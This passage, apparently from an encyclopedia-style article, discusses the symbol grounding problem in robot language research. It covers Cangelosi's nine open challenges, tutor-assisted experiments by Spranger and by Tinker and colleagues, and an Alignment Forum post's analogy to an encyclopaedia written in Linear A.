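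### From labels to a language

Cangelosi agrees with Steels about only part of the problem. He divides it into three tasks: linking symbols to things in the world, linking symbols to one another, and getting a group to share them. In 2011 he saw much progress on the first and third tasks, but thought the task of linking symbols to one another was not really solved at all.

These links let people say and understand new things, such as Harnad's description of a zebra as a "horse with stripes". Cangelosi argues that without such links, a word is closer to an *index*, Peirce's term for a sign tied directly to what it indicates, as smoke is to fire. Most words in the Talking Heads experiment were labels of this kind. Many models that did include grammar had built-in grammatical categories, so they could not explain where grammar comes from.

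Cangelosi listed nine open challenges for researchers:

- If the grounding problem is solved, why can't robots learn language as children do?
- How do labels develop into a full language, and is the change gradual or sudden?
- Can models that ignore grounding tell us anything about human thought?
- How important is child development, including the biases that help infants learn words?
- Which robot experiment would be a real breakthrough?
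- What kinds of internal representation do labels and symbols need, if any?
- How can a robot ground abstract concepts such as beauty, happiness and time?
- What grounds "if", "the", numbers and word endings?
- How can models reproduce psychologists' findings on the body's role in language?

Later experiments made some progress on combining words, but with help from the designers. Spranger's agents used grammatical markers to distinguish interpretations that he had supplied, and Tinker and colleagues' robot learned to recombine commands that a tutor had supplied. By Steels's standard, learning from a tutor does not solve the grounding problem.

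*syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats grounding as a practical problem that an algorithm can solve to some extent. It gives the example of a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The encyclopaedia is almost useless by itself, but a much shorter text in both Linear A and English would make all its information available. A robot might likewise need only a modest number of grounded words to make use of a huge network of other words. But unlike the encyclopaedia's reader, who already knows English, a robot in a formation experiment has no earlier language to translate into.
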